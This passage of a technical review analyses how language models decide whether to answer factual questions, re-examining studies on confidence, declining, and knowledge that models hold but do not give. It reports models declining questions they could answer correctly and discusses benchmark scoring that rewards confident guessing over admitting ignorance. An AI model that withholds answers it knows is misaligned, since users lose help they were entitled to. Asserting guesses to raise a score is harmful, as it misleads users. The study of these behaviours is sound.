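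In a preregistered study, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured these slopes for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. These are the slopes at temperature 1:

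| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no instruction training | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. Experiments on human recognition memory typically give a slope of about 0.8. A slope below 1 means that a model's confidence varies more across its right answers, from very high to barely any, than across its wrong ones. If such a model becomes strict, nearly every answer it still gives will be right, but it will also withhold many correct answers. A low slope also makes the simple *d*′ misleading. With a slope of 0.6, *d*′ rises as the model declines more questions, even though the model stays on the same ROC curve.

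The area under the curve rose with temperature for every model and question set, although Cacioli had predicted that temperature would shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. For the Llama model without instruction training, the area rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on TriviaQA while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Higher temperatures spread the probabilities of right and wrong answers further apart without the model learning anything. Comparisons of sensitivity therefore need one fixed temperature.

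At temperature 1, the two Llama models had almost the same sensitivity on TriviaQA, but the instruction-trained one had a laxer criterion. That fits the 2024 *Nature* study, in which instruction-trained models rarely avoided a question.

The slopes are less reliable than they look in the table. In a human check, the grader missed 30.1% of correct answers. Cacioli argues that this affects all conditions alike, but counting correct answers as wrong changes the spread of the "wrong" group and therefore the slope, which is a ratio of spreads. Log-probability is also higher for familiar phrasing, and in most conditions the models gave their own wrong answers a higher probability than the reference answers. The study scored answers that the models gave, not decisions to decline, so the slopes may not apply to admissions of not knowing.

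### GPT-4o with a fifth option

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied when language models decline to answer in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. This time they also told the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

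GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose. With the fifth option, it attempted 43.4% and got 69.1% of those right. K is therefore 0.64, A is 0.43 and C is 0.69. Since GPT-4o attempted fewer questions than it could answer, perfect placement would have made every attempt correct. Its placement was poor, with a score of about 0.15 and a *d*′ of about 0.26. Both figures pool all the questions, so some of this modest gain may come from differences in difficulty. Lucky guesses among four options also make it harder to separate knowing from not knowing. The assumption of unchanged knowledge holds only roughly, because GPT-4o's original choice was still its top choice among the four real options in only 82% of cases.

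Kumaran and colleagues studied what predicts which questions GPT-4o declines. They compared the model's confidence with a difficulty score, a measure of how easily relevant text could be retrieved, and features of the question's wording. In a statistical model that included all of these, the standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

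Confidence was the best predictor in the set, but a weak one. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.11 and difficulty alone 0.02. The paper also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. If confidence varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones, a model with that score that answered only the 43% of questions where its confidence was highest would be right about 94% of the time, but GPT-4o was right 69% of the time. Either GPT-4o made little use of the information it had, or the 0.90 overstates how well its confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones.

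To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found a direction in that activity that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence trials, and added or subtracted it as the model read new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. Between those two extremes, its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. In signal detection terms, the intervention greatly changed the model's criterion for answering, but the model had little sensitivity, meaning it was poor at telling questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

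A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. I put less weight on that split than on the steering itself, because the researchers defined confidence partly by the probability of the "decline" option, which is nearly the outcome they wanted to explain.

### Nineteen models and one sense of difficulty

A preliminary study from the company Pareto AI appears to suggest the opposite. In an undated blog post, *LLM Metacognition*, Moran and colleagues asked 19 models whether they thought they could answer a question, then had them answer it. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading test, with the passages removed so the models had to rely on memory.

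The models' predictions were better than chance. But when the researchers analysed which questions each model said yes to, one shared factor explained 55% of the variation. A second factor explained 30%, but they treated it as an artefact because a similar one appeared in scrambled data with no shared signal. They concluded that the models judge difficulty similarly and differ mainly in how hard a question must be before they stop saying yes. Across models, average confidence had almost no relation to average accuracy (slope 0.097, p = 0.5).

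They then shifted the internal state of Mistral-7B, which wasn't among the 19, along a single direction. By adjusting only the size of the shift, they could match any of the other models' yes and no answers about 80% of the time.

The two studies define difficulty differently. This largely explains how GPT-4o's own confidence can beat difficulty by a factor of ten in predicting its admissions, even if models go by a shared sense of difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o's own accuracy over repeated runs, whereas Pareto AI's factor is whatever the models' predictions have in common. GPT-4o's confidence could easily contain a large part of that common factor. Nobody checked whether another model's confidence would have predicted GPT-4o's admissions just as well.

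It also matters when the model's confidence is measured. Pareto AI's models judged the question before answering, while GPT-4o's confidence came from choosing among visible options. In Gemma, the researchers could read almost no confidence signal at the end of the question, but a clear one after the options. A prediction made from the question alone may be based on little except how hard the question looks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pareto AI let its models write out their reasoning first, and a model could have tried to recall the answer there.

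The Pareto AI results also don't rule out self-knowledge. Facts that are obscure to one model are usually obscure to the rest, so 19 models with perfect self-knowledge would still often agree. Some SQuAD questions make no sense without their passage, which would also increase agreement. The flat slope compares model averages, which depend heavily on how readily each model says yes, and doesn't measure whether a given model says yes to the right questions. The post doesn't report how many questions it used, and it leaves open whether anything specific to each model remains once the shared factor is removed. The within-difficulty test checks for that remainder.

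The choice of models may also have made the DeepMind result look stronger than it is. The researchers dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of questions, so their finding that confidence guided every model applies only to models that decline often enough to study.

### Separate signals in a small Llama model

A model could have information about whether it is right without using it to decide whether to answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for such information with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state just before the first word of the reply. Kazei compared each probe with the best of several classifiers that were given only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and any year it mentioned. The margin between them is a rough measure of how much information the model has beyond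 those features.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe for correctness beat the question-only classifiers by 25 percentage points on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, and by 21 on TriviaQA. About 83% of the margin remained when Kazei left refusals out of the evaluation, so the probe wasn't just detecting that the model was about to decline. A different probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, had a margin of 18 to 25 points. The model therefore seems to contain a signal about whether its answer will be right, as well as one about whether it will decline.

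Qwen3-1.7B had a correctness margin of only 4 points on PopQA, and the larger Qwen3-4B had 6, so size doesn't explain Llama's lead. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Qwen's developers describe no such step.

Qwen3-1.7B's refusals also clearly depend on surface features of the question. On Kazei's set of 784 questions, all 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and most of those questions name a recent year. The model refused none of the obscure older questions, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. When Kazei pushed the model's internal state away from refusing, most of the refusals became wrong answers, so the refusals hadn't been replacing many correct answers.

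The Llama result needs repeating because it rests on one run of 800 questions per set, graded by Qwen3-1.7B. On Kazei's own questions, Llama's refusal margin was only 2 points, within the noise. However, Llama declined nearly all the recent questions it couldn't answer, which left few wrong answers to compare. Also, a probe can find information that the model never uses.

### How the attempt curve should move with the stakes

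With an error penalty of *w*, an answer pays only if its chance of being right exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). Call that threshold *t*. To make a model answer only above a chosen *t*, set the penalty to

$$w = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the best policy is to answer everything.

How far the attempt curve should move as *t* rises depends on what the model can tell about individual questions. Suppose it can judge only the difficulty level. Its confidence at difficulty *d* is then K(*d*), and it should answer everything up to the point where K falls to *t* and nothing beyond. If K is logistic with midpoint *m* and slope *s*, this point is

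$$d_t = m - \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{t}{1-t} = m - \frac{\ln w}{s}$$

Each tripling of the penalty moves the admission midpoint towards easier questions by the same distance, 1.1/*s*.

Suppose a model's confidence is 1 on every question it can answer correctly and 0 on all others. It should attempt the same questions at every threshold between 0 and 1, so its attempt curve stays exactly on K as the threshold changes.

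Real models fall somewhere in between, so a curve that stays put isn't proof of poor calibration. Accuracy settles the matter. If a model attempts only questions on which its chance exceeds *t*, then C must be at least *t* at every difficulty. Its correct answers can't exceed K either, so its attempt rate can't exceed K/*t*. With the knowledge curve from the invented example (*m* = 4, *s* = 1.2), these are the limits:

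| Threshold *t* | Penalty *w* | Admission midpoint if the model knows only the difficulty | Highest attempt rate, tier 4 | Highest attempt rate, tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4.0 | 100% | 46% |
| 75% | 3 | 3.1 | 67% | 31% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 | 56% | 26% |

Kumaran and colleagues gave each model an explicit threshold, telling it to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o declined more often as T rose, but it was far too cautious. When told to answer only if it was more than 50% confident, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 82%, according to the fitted formula.

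The same instructions had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions and chose the one under which Gemma declined every question at T = 100. With that prompt Gemma followed the threshold, but the researchers had chosen the prompt because it produced this behavior.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

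Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of not knowing, so a guess with any chance of being right is the better choice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this scoring shapes the models, because developers choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores. A change that replaces wrong answers with admissions usually turns a few correct answers into admissions too, which lowers accuracy and makes the change look like a step backwards. In the paper's review of popular benchmarks, the vast majority gave wrong answers and admissions the same score.

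They also offer an explanation of where the errors come from. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that a model fitted to error-free text will still make errors at roughly the rate at which facts appear exactly once in that text, or more. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. The theorem covers an idealised model before any later training, and requires its probabilities to match the frequencies in its training text, which is a special sense of calibration. A model trained to admit ignorance can escape the result by giving up that match and still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense.

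They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, including the penalty for a wrong answer. To show how this affects developers' incentives, they tested a simple safeguard on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table gives the share of correct answers when the prompt doesn't mention scoring, and the net score when the prompt sets a threshold of 50%, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1.

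| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Net score, rule stated | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14% when the prompt stated no scoring rule. It raises every model's net score. It also helped slightly when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, but there the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

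Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still declined far too few questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question.

The prompt that asks for a best guess also works as a forced-answer run. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% correct to 46%, while the other three models, which already answered almost everything, hardly changed. By default, Claude attempted about 67% of the questions and got 55% of those right, which gives a placement score of roughly 0.4 over the whole test. The best-guess prompt also put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini, reversing their order on plain accuracy.

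Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to follow a threshold stated in a test and still assert answers it is unsure of in ordinary conversation, so the attempt curve under a plain prompt remains worth measuring.

### Announced rewards in I-CALM

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt alone can make a model decline the right questions. The prompt listed the points for each outcome, asked the model to state its confidence and, in the full version, added five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. If the model said it didn't know, it also had to give a best guess in the same reply, so a single run yields K, A and C.

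The paper's most detailed results are for GPT-5 mini on the 14,267 questions of PopQA. An appendix lists the identifier for GPT-5.5 instead, so the model's identity isn't certain. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If admitting ignorance earned *r* points, answering had the higher expected score when the chance of being right exceeded (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for admitting | Threshold *t* | Attempted | Correct when attempted | Attempted, with principles | Correct when attempted, with principles |
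|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% | 85% | 51% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% | 58% | 59% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 58% | 56% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 58% | 59% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% | 60% | 61% | 62% |

Mentioning a reward for admitting ignorance reduced attempts by 16 percentage points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced them by only another 4, although it raised the confidence needed to justify an attempt from 60% to 90%. A flat attempt rate would be fine if the model's confidence perfectly separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but only 60% of its attempts were correct at the higher reward, when at least 90% should have been. It scored about 0.41 points per question, and would have scored 0.8 by admitting ignorance every time.

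More extreme scoring makes it clearer that the model wasn't working out a threshold. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, the share of its attempts that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When they offered 40 points for admitting it didn't know and 1 for a correct answer, it had no reason to answer, yet it still attempted 68% of the questions it would have got right. It seems to treat the points it is told about as a general hint to be careful.

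Zong and colleagues use H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, to measure how well the admissions are placed. At a reward of 0.4, H − F was 0.21 when the reward wasn't mentioned, 0.38 when it was, and 0.44 when the principles were added. They interpret the rise as better targeting, but H − F also depends on the criterion. A model that answers nearly everything has both rates close to 1, so the difference is small however good its judgement. Converted to *d*′, the three results are 1.12, 1.23 and 1.22. With a *d*′ of 1.12, moving the criterion alone could have raised H − F to 0.42. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a greater willingness to decline.

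With the principles, *d*′ rose to about 1.5 at rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, but this may not be a real gain in sensitivity. In the same settings, the forced accuracy implied by the published rates dropped to about 42%, from 45% with no reward mentioned. The principles can't have removed facts from the model, but it may have guessed less carefully after saying that it didn't know. That alone would make its admissions look better placed. A *z*-ROC slope of 0.6, similar to those Cacioli found for instruction-trained models, would also produce most of the rise without any change in sensitivity.

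A fairer comparison holds the number of attempts fixed. Zong and colleagues did this by asking each model to state its confidence, without rewards or principles in the prompt, and keeping the same number of its most confident answers. Against that baseline, the full prompt lowered H − F by 8% for GPT-5 mini and raised it by 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% for Llama-3-8B. The paper's headline improvement of 28.7% is the average of these three changes, and most of it comes from Llama.

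The study also comes close to a within-difficulty test. Zong and colleagues ranked PopQA questions by the popularity of their subjects and analysed the top and bottom thirds separately. In both thirds, the reward and then the principles lowered the share of attempts that were wrong and raised H − F, and wrong answers fell more on rare subjects. So the extra admissions weren't simply falling on the obscure questions. But each third still covers a wide range of popularity, and the same doubts about H − F and careless guesses apply within it. Forced answers from a separate conversation would remove the doubt about guesses, and comparing whole ROC curves would show whether the prompt improves the model's judgement or only makes it more reluctant to answer.

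## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge withheld or not retrieved

A model that says it doesn't know the founding year of Hunan Normal University may never have learned it. Or it may have learned the year but be too cautious to give it, or fail to retrieve it from that wording of the question. A wrong year is just as ambiguous, since the model may give the right one if asked differently.

The results of an optional run put limits on what the model could answer if it had to. It should get at least the questions it has already answered correctly, and at most those plus every question it declined:

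$$A\,C \;\le\; K \;\le\; A\,C + (1 - A)$$

For gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, these limits are 22% and 74%. Follow-up tests can narrow that range and show whether the model can retrieve some of the facts it got wrong, which the formula doesn't account for.

| Follow-up | What a new correct answer suggests | How guessing gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Require an answer | The model was withholding it | One lucky guess per question |
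| Reword the question | The first wording didn't bring it out | Each rewording is another guess |
| Ask again | The model retrieves it only some of the time | Each repeat is another guess |
| Allow reasoning | Retrieval takes intermediate steps | The model can narrow down the candidates |
| Reverse the question | The model can reach the fact from the other end | The reverse answer may be easier to guess |
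| Offer choices | The model recognises the answer | One in four by chance, more after ruling out options |

The later tests change the task more, and the last one shows the model the answer. Each follow-up, like the forced-answer run, should be run in a new conversation.

### Requiring an answer

With the best-guess prompt that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions it had been declining and got roughly a quarter of them right.

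Some of these correct answers will be lucky guesses. To estimate how many, researchers can compare each forced answer with the correct answers to other questions of the same kind. If a model's guesses at museum founding years match the years of other museums chosen at random 1% of the time, luck adds about one percentage point to its accuracy on museums it knows nothing about. A guess based on the museum's city or collection would be right somewhat more often.

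Without a run that forces models to answer, comparing two models can suggest that one is withholding knowledge but can't prove it. On *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Li infers that Sonnet 4 still knows much of what it declines to answer.

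Another of Li's results gives this some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own score drops by 11.0 points when reasoning is switched on, which Li attributes largely to more refusals. Switching on reasoning can't remove facts from a model, so caution alone can apparently hide a lot of knowledge.

But the inference assumes that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of either model. If Sonnet 4 had learned fewer obscure facts and declined for that reason, it would also show a low score and many refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered most of the questions whose answers it didn't know, so its score includes lucky guesses that Sonnet 4 never made.

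The refusal rates on tier 5 can't explain the whole gap either. The overall score is the average of seven tiers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 85% of tier 5, so that tier can account for at most 12 of the 21.5 points. Li calls the gap an artefact of refusal policy in one place, but elsewhere makes the more cautious and correct claim that the earlier model's answers make withheld knowledge plausible without proving it. Making Sonnet 4 answer the questions it declined would directly test whether it withheld knowledge.

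### Rewording the question

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether rewording a question can correct a wrong answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They prepared 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with several instructions and five decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. They then sorted the questions that a model had first failed into three groups:

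- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
- Confabulation: every version gets a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty: no version gets the right answer, and at least one gets an admission or a hedge.

The researchers did this first with three instructions that asked only for an answer, and then with a fourth that invited the model to say "I don't know". These are the shares with ten paraphrases:

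| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With the invitation added | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Rewording or a change of settings therefore corrected more than 60% of these errors at least once. The shares don't show how common each kind of error is in general, because the researchers built the question set to cover all the categories.

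Inviting the model to admit ignorance moved most of the confabulations into the third group, so many of the persistent wrong assertions depended on instructions that didn't allow it to express doubt. But a single admission among all the versions is enough to count towards that group, so this doesn't mean that the model would usually admit ignorance.

Guessing is a bigger problem for the first group. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer and each guess has a 2% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, it has a 45% chance of guessing right at least once in 30 tries, and the question then counts as a semantic illusion. The researchers checked that the paraphrases didn't make the correct answer more probable. This rules out hints in the wording, but some correct answers could still be lucky guesses.

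How often the right answer appears helps to tell luck from knowledge. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the variants correctly and Llama 13%. Getting at least five out of 30 right by guessing is very unlikely if each guess has a 2% chance of being correct. If the chance is 10%, as when a question has only a few plausible answers, it would happen on about 18% of questions. Some of the semantic illusions below the median may also rest on only one or two correct replies.

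The confabulation share, by contrast, errs on the high side. Adding paraphrases can only move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion, so Kim and colleagues treat that share as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting can't reach.

The labels do seem to capture a real difference. Kim and colleagues also tested seven published methods that use signs of uncertainty to find and correct errors. These methods were given only the original question, yet they corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 4% of the confabulations. Some of that difference may again be luck, because a wrong answer is easier to correct by chance when the question has few plausible answers.

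### Asking the same question again

Repeatedly asking a model a question it declined, in the same words, can show whether it could have answered. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models to decline more appropriately, tested Llama 3 8B Instruct this way. The study took questions from Natural Questions that the model had answered with "I don't know" and sampled a separate group of replies to each. It then calculated what share of the answers in each group were correct, leaving out replies that declined.

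Accuracy was low on many of these questions, but above 50% on some and close to 100% on others. The model had declined to answer the questions in this last group even though it was nearly always right when it did answer them.

This directly checks whether the admissions were necessary, but it isn't a closed-book test. The model was given five retrieved Wikipedia passages, so a correct answer may have come from them and not from memory. The researchers also had to leave out questions where every new reply was an admission, since there were no answers to grade. Forcing the model to answer would have covered those questions too.

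Accuracy can also rest on very few answers. A model that declines a question seven times out of eight and answers correctly once has an accuracy of 100%. *CalibraRL* calculates its training rewards with a formula that takes the number of answers into account, and the same formula would suit this measurement. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that the model's true accuracy is below one half is then 25% after one correct answer out of one, and under 2% after five out of five.

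### Letting the model reason

Reasoning raised the IKP score by an average of 2.3 points across Li's 30 pairs of models, but the changes ranged from −11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li also describes the effect as a flat bonus of about two points, which is misleading because the changes varied so much.

The benefit of reasoning was greatest on tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared on tier 7. Li takes this as a sign that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but can't supply facts it never stored. The pattern is an average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from it, rising from 16.5% to 46.4% on tier 6, a tier well beyond those where most models benefited.

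These scores don't isolate retrieval, because the models could decline to answer both with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 14.6 points with reasoning, and some of that gain may come from declining less often. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to require an answer in both conditions.

Reasoning also improves guesses. A model that never stored a club's founding year might recall when the sport reached the club's city and pick a year soon after. If that year is right, the forced-answer curve rises even though the model was guessing.

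### Facts encoded but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate facts that a model never stored from those it stored but can't retrieve. The researchers, most of them at Google, asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without.

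To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers show it the Wikipedia article up to just before the answer. For example, the article on the rock band Oasis breaks off before naming the venue of the band's first gig, the Boardwalk club. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question placed at the end. The fact counts as encoded if, with reasoning switched off, more than half of the model's gradable replies to either task are correct.

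A fact counts as known only if the model reaches the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions. For example, two direct questions ask, in different words, where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse questions ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A fact that is encoded but not known, even with reasoning, is a recall failure.

| Model | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Recall failure | Not encoded |
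|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 2.0% |

The last column is the remainder, which includes a few facts that models seem to have worked out by reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 26–34% without reasoning, or 11–12% even with it. Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude in Google's blog post about the study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, that the main obstacle for the strongest models is now using knowledge rather than acquiring it.

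Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two encoding tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four knowledge tasks. Suppose it passes each task 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would then encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, although the tasks are equally hard. Real results for the same fact are probably correlated, which would make this effect smaller. If a knowledge curve uses one direct question per fact, the more relevant figure is the 83% of its encoded facts that GPT-5 recalled when asked directly.

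The encoding test may also count some facts as stored when they aren't. A long passage about a band narrows down the possible venues, so a model might infer the right one. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing answers that are hard to guess from the text.

Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. GPT-5 had encoded 91% of the rare facts and 98% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled only 53% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 78% of the popular ones. With reasoning, it recalled 79% and 94%. A falling knowledge curve may therefore partly reflect harder retrieval. But every fact in the study appears on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the results may not extend to facts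 that appear only on a few obscure web pages.

Reasoning let models built for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The researchers argue that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they have encoded. They acknowledge that inference could produce a similar difference, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They still favor the retrieval explanation because these questions don't require several steps of deduction.

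Across 104 statistical tests, the Google study found no significant difference between questions worded like the source and more natural rewordings. This can be consistent with the errors that Kim and colleagues corrected by rewording, because two wordings can have the same average even if they fail on different facts. Kim and colleagues also needed only one success among many attempts, and used smaller models than most in the Google study.

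The study can't show how much knowledge models withhold because it leaves unattempted replies out of the grade. Those replies and the partly correct ones together made up less than 5% of the total. A model that declines as often as Sonnet 4 would first need a run in which it must answer.

### Reversing the question and offering choices

Models often learn a fact in one direction and fail to produce it in the other, a pattern that researchers call the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues tested whether the reverse link is really missing by also offering four possible answers. These are GPT-5's results on the facts it had encoded:

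| Question | Open | Open, with reasoning | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 83% | 95% | 86% |
| Reverse | 74% | 93% | 91% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5 did worse on open reverse questions than on direct ones. Reasoning nearly closed the gap, and reverse questions were easier than direct ones when the model could choose from four options. This suggests that the model had stored the link but often couldn't produce the name when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models recalled less on reverse questions, but none was clearly worse at them when it could choose from a list.

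Answer options make guessing much easier. A model that picks at random from four options would get more than half of eight replies right on only about 3% of questions, but one that can rule out two options and picks at random between the others would do so on 36%. Guessing should help on direct questions too, but there the options raised GPT-5's result by only three points, compared with 17 on reverse questions. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement on reverse questions, unless their wrong options were easier to rule out.

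A correct answer to a multiple-choice question shows that the model can recognise the answer, but a user who asks an open question needs the model to produce it. Multiple-choice results therefore belong on a separate curve.

### Reporting the knowledge curve

On the same set of facts, GPT-5 knew 62% without reasoning and 84% with it, and had encoded 95% by the article test. Any of these figures could be taken as the amount the model knows, so the forced-answer curve K(*d*) should be reported as the knowledge a model can reach under a stated procedure. That procedure includes the wording, the instruction to answer, whether the model may reason, the number of tries and the rule for combining them.

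The rule for combining repeated tries can by itself move the midpoint a long way. The invented models from earlier have a knowledge midpoint at tier 4 and a slope of 1.2. If each guess on a question they don't know has a 2% chance of being right, the midpoint stays at about 4 with one try per question. It moves to about 6 if a question is scored as correct when at least one of 30 independent tries is right, even though the models' knowledge hasn't changed.

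The average share of correct replies is a better basis for the main curve than the share of questions with at least one correct reply, because extra tries make the average more precise without raising it. Researchers can plot the other measure as a second curve, next to the share that guessing would produce with the same number of tries. If a model never gives the right answer to a question under any procedure tried, the accurate label is "not reached", since an untried procedure may still elicit it.

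## Reading model size and training frequency from the knowledge curve

How far a model's knowledge extends into obscure facts depends mainly on how much it can store and how often its training text repeated each fact. Smith, Shock and colleagues predicted recall from a model's size and a topic's frequency. Li did the reverse, using recall to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret.

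### Why recall falls along an S-shape

Li cites experiments that put a model's capacity for factual knowledge at roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A founding year takes about 9 bits to store, because it could be any of about 500 plausible years. At 2 bits per parameter, each year takes at least four or five parameters.

Training text also covers subjects very unevenly. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated the imbalance from 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. A concept's frequency falls roughly as its rank to the power of −1.23, so the 1,000th most common concept appears about one-seventeenth as often as the 100th.

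A model's limited room and the uneven coverage of facts in its training text together produce a threshold for recall. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has separate internal directions, so the representations overlap and interfere, which researchers call superposition. According to Smith and colleagues, repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and the model recalls the fact only if that signal is stronger than the interference. A larger model has more directions and less interference, so it can recall rarer facts.

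If a model knew every fact above a certain training frequency and none below it, its knowledge curve would be a single step. Real curves are smoother partly because stand-ins for difficulty, such as page views, only roughly track how often the training text repeats a fact. At middling difficulty, some facts are above the threshold and others below it, so the share the model knows falls gradually. If the mismatch between the stand-in and the true frequency is bell-shaped, the curve is the S-curve of the psychometric function. A worse stand-in makes the slope gentler, even if the model's threshold is sharp.

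### Ten references on each of 24 topics

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with only 32 works. An automatic service called SourceVerify looked up the 8,913 references in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other indexes, and scored how well each one's title, authors, year, venue and identifier matched a real work. A language model, Kimi K2, judged whether each reference was relevant to the topic. The product of the two scores is the reference's quality, between 0 and 1.

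SourceVerify agreed with human raters on 94.4% of 301 ratings. All 17 disagreements involved real papers that the service failed to confirm, so it did not confirm any invented ones. Smith co-founded the service, and the comparison excluded Smith's ratings.

The prompt required ten references and didn't allow commentary, so the models couldn't admit that they didn't know. The results are therefore closer to a forced-answer curve than to an attempt curve. Unlike in a true forced-answer test, though, each model chose which works to list. A model asked about climate change can name ten widely cited papers, whereas a fixed set of questions would also cover papers it has barely seen.

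The main analysis covers 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All 16 are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every word. With *P* as the number of parameters in billions and *S* as the number of works on the topic, the fitted formula is

$$\text{quality} = \text{logistic}(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

Setting quality to one half gives a midpoint on the scale of topic frequency:

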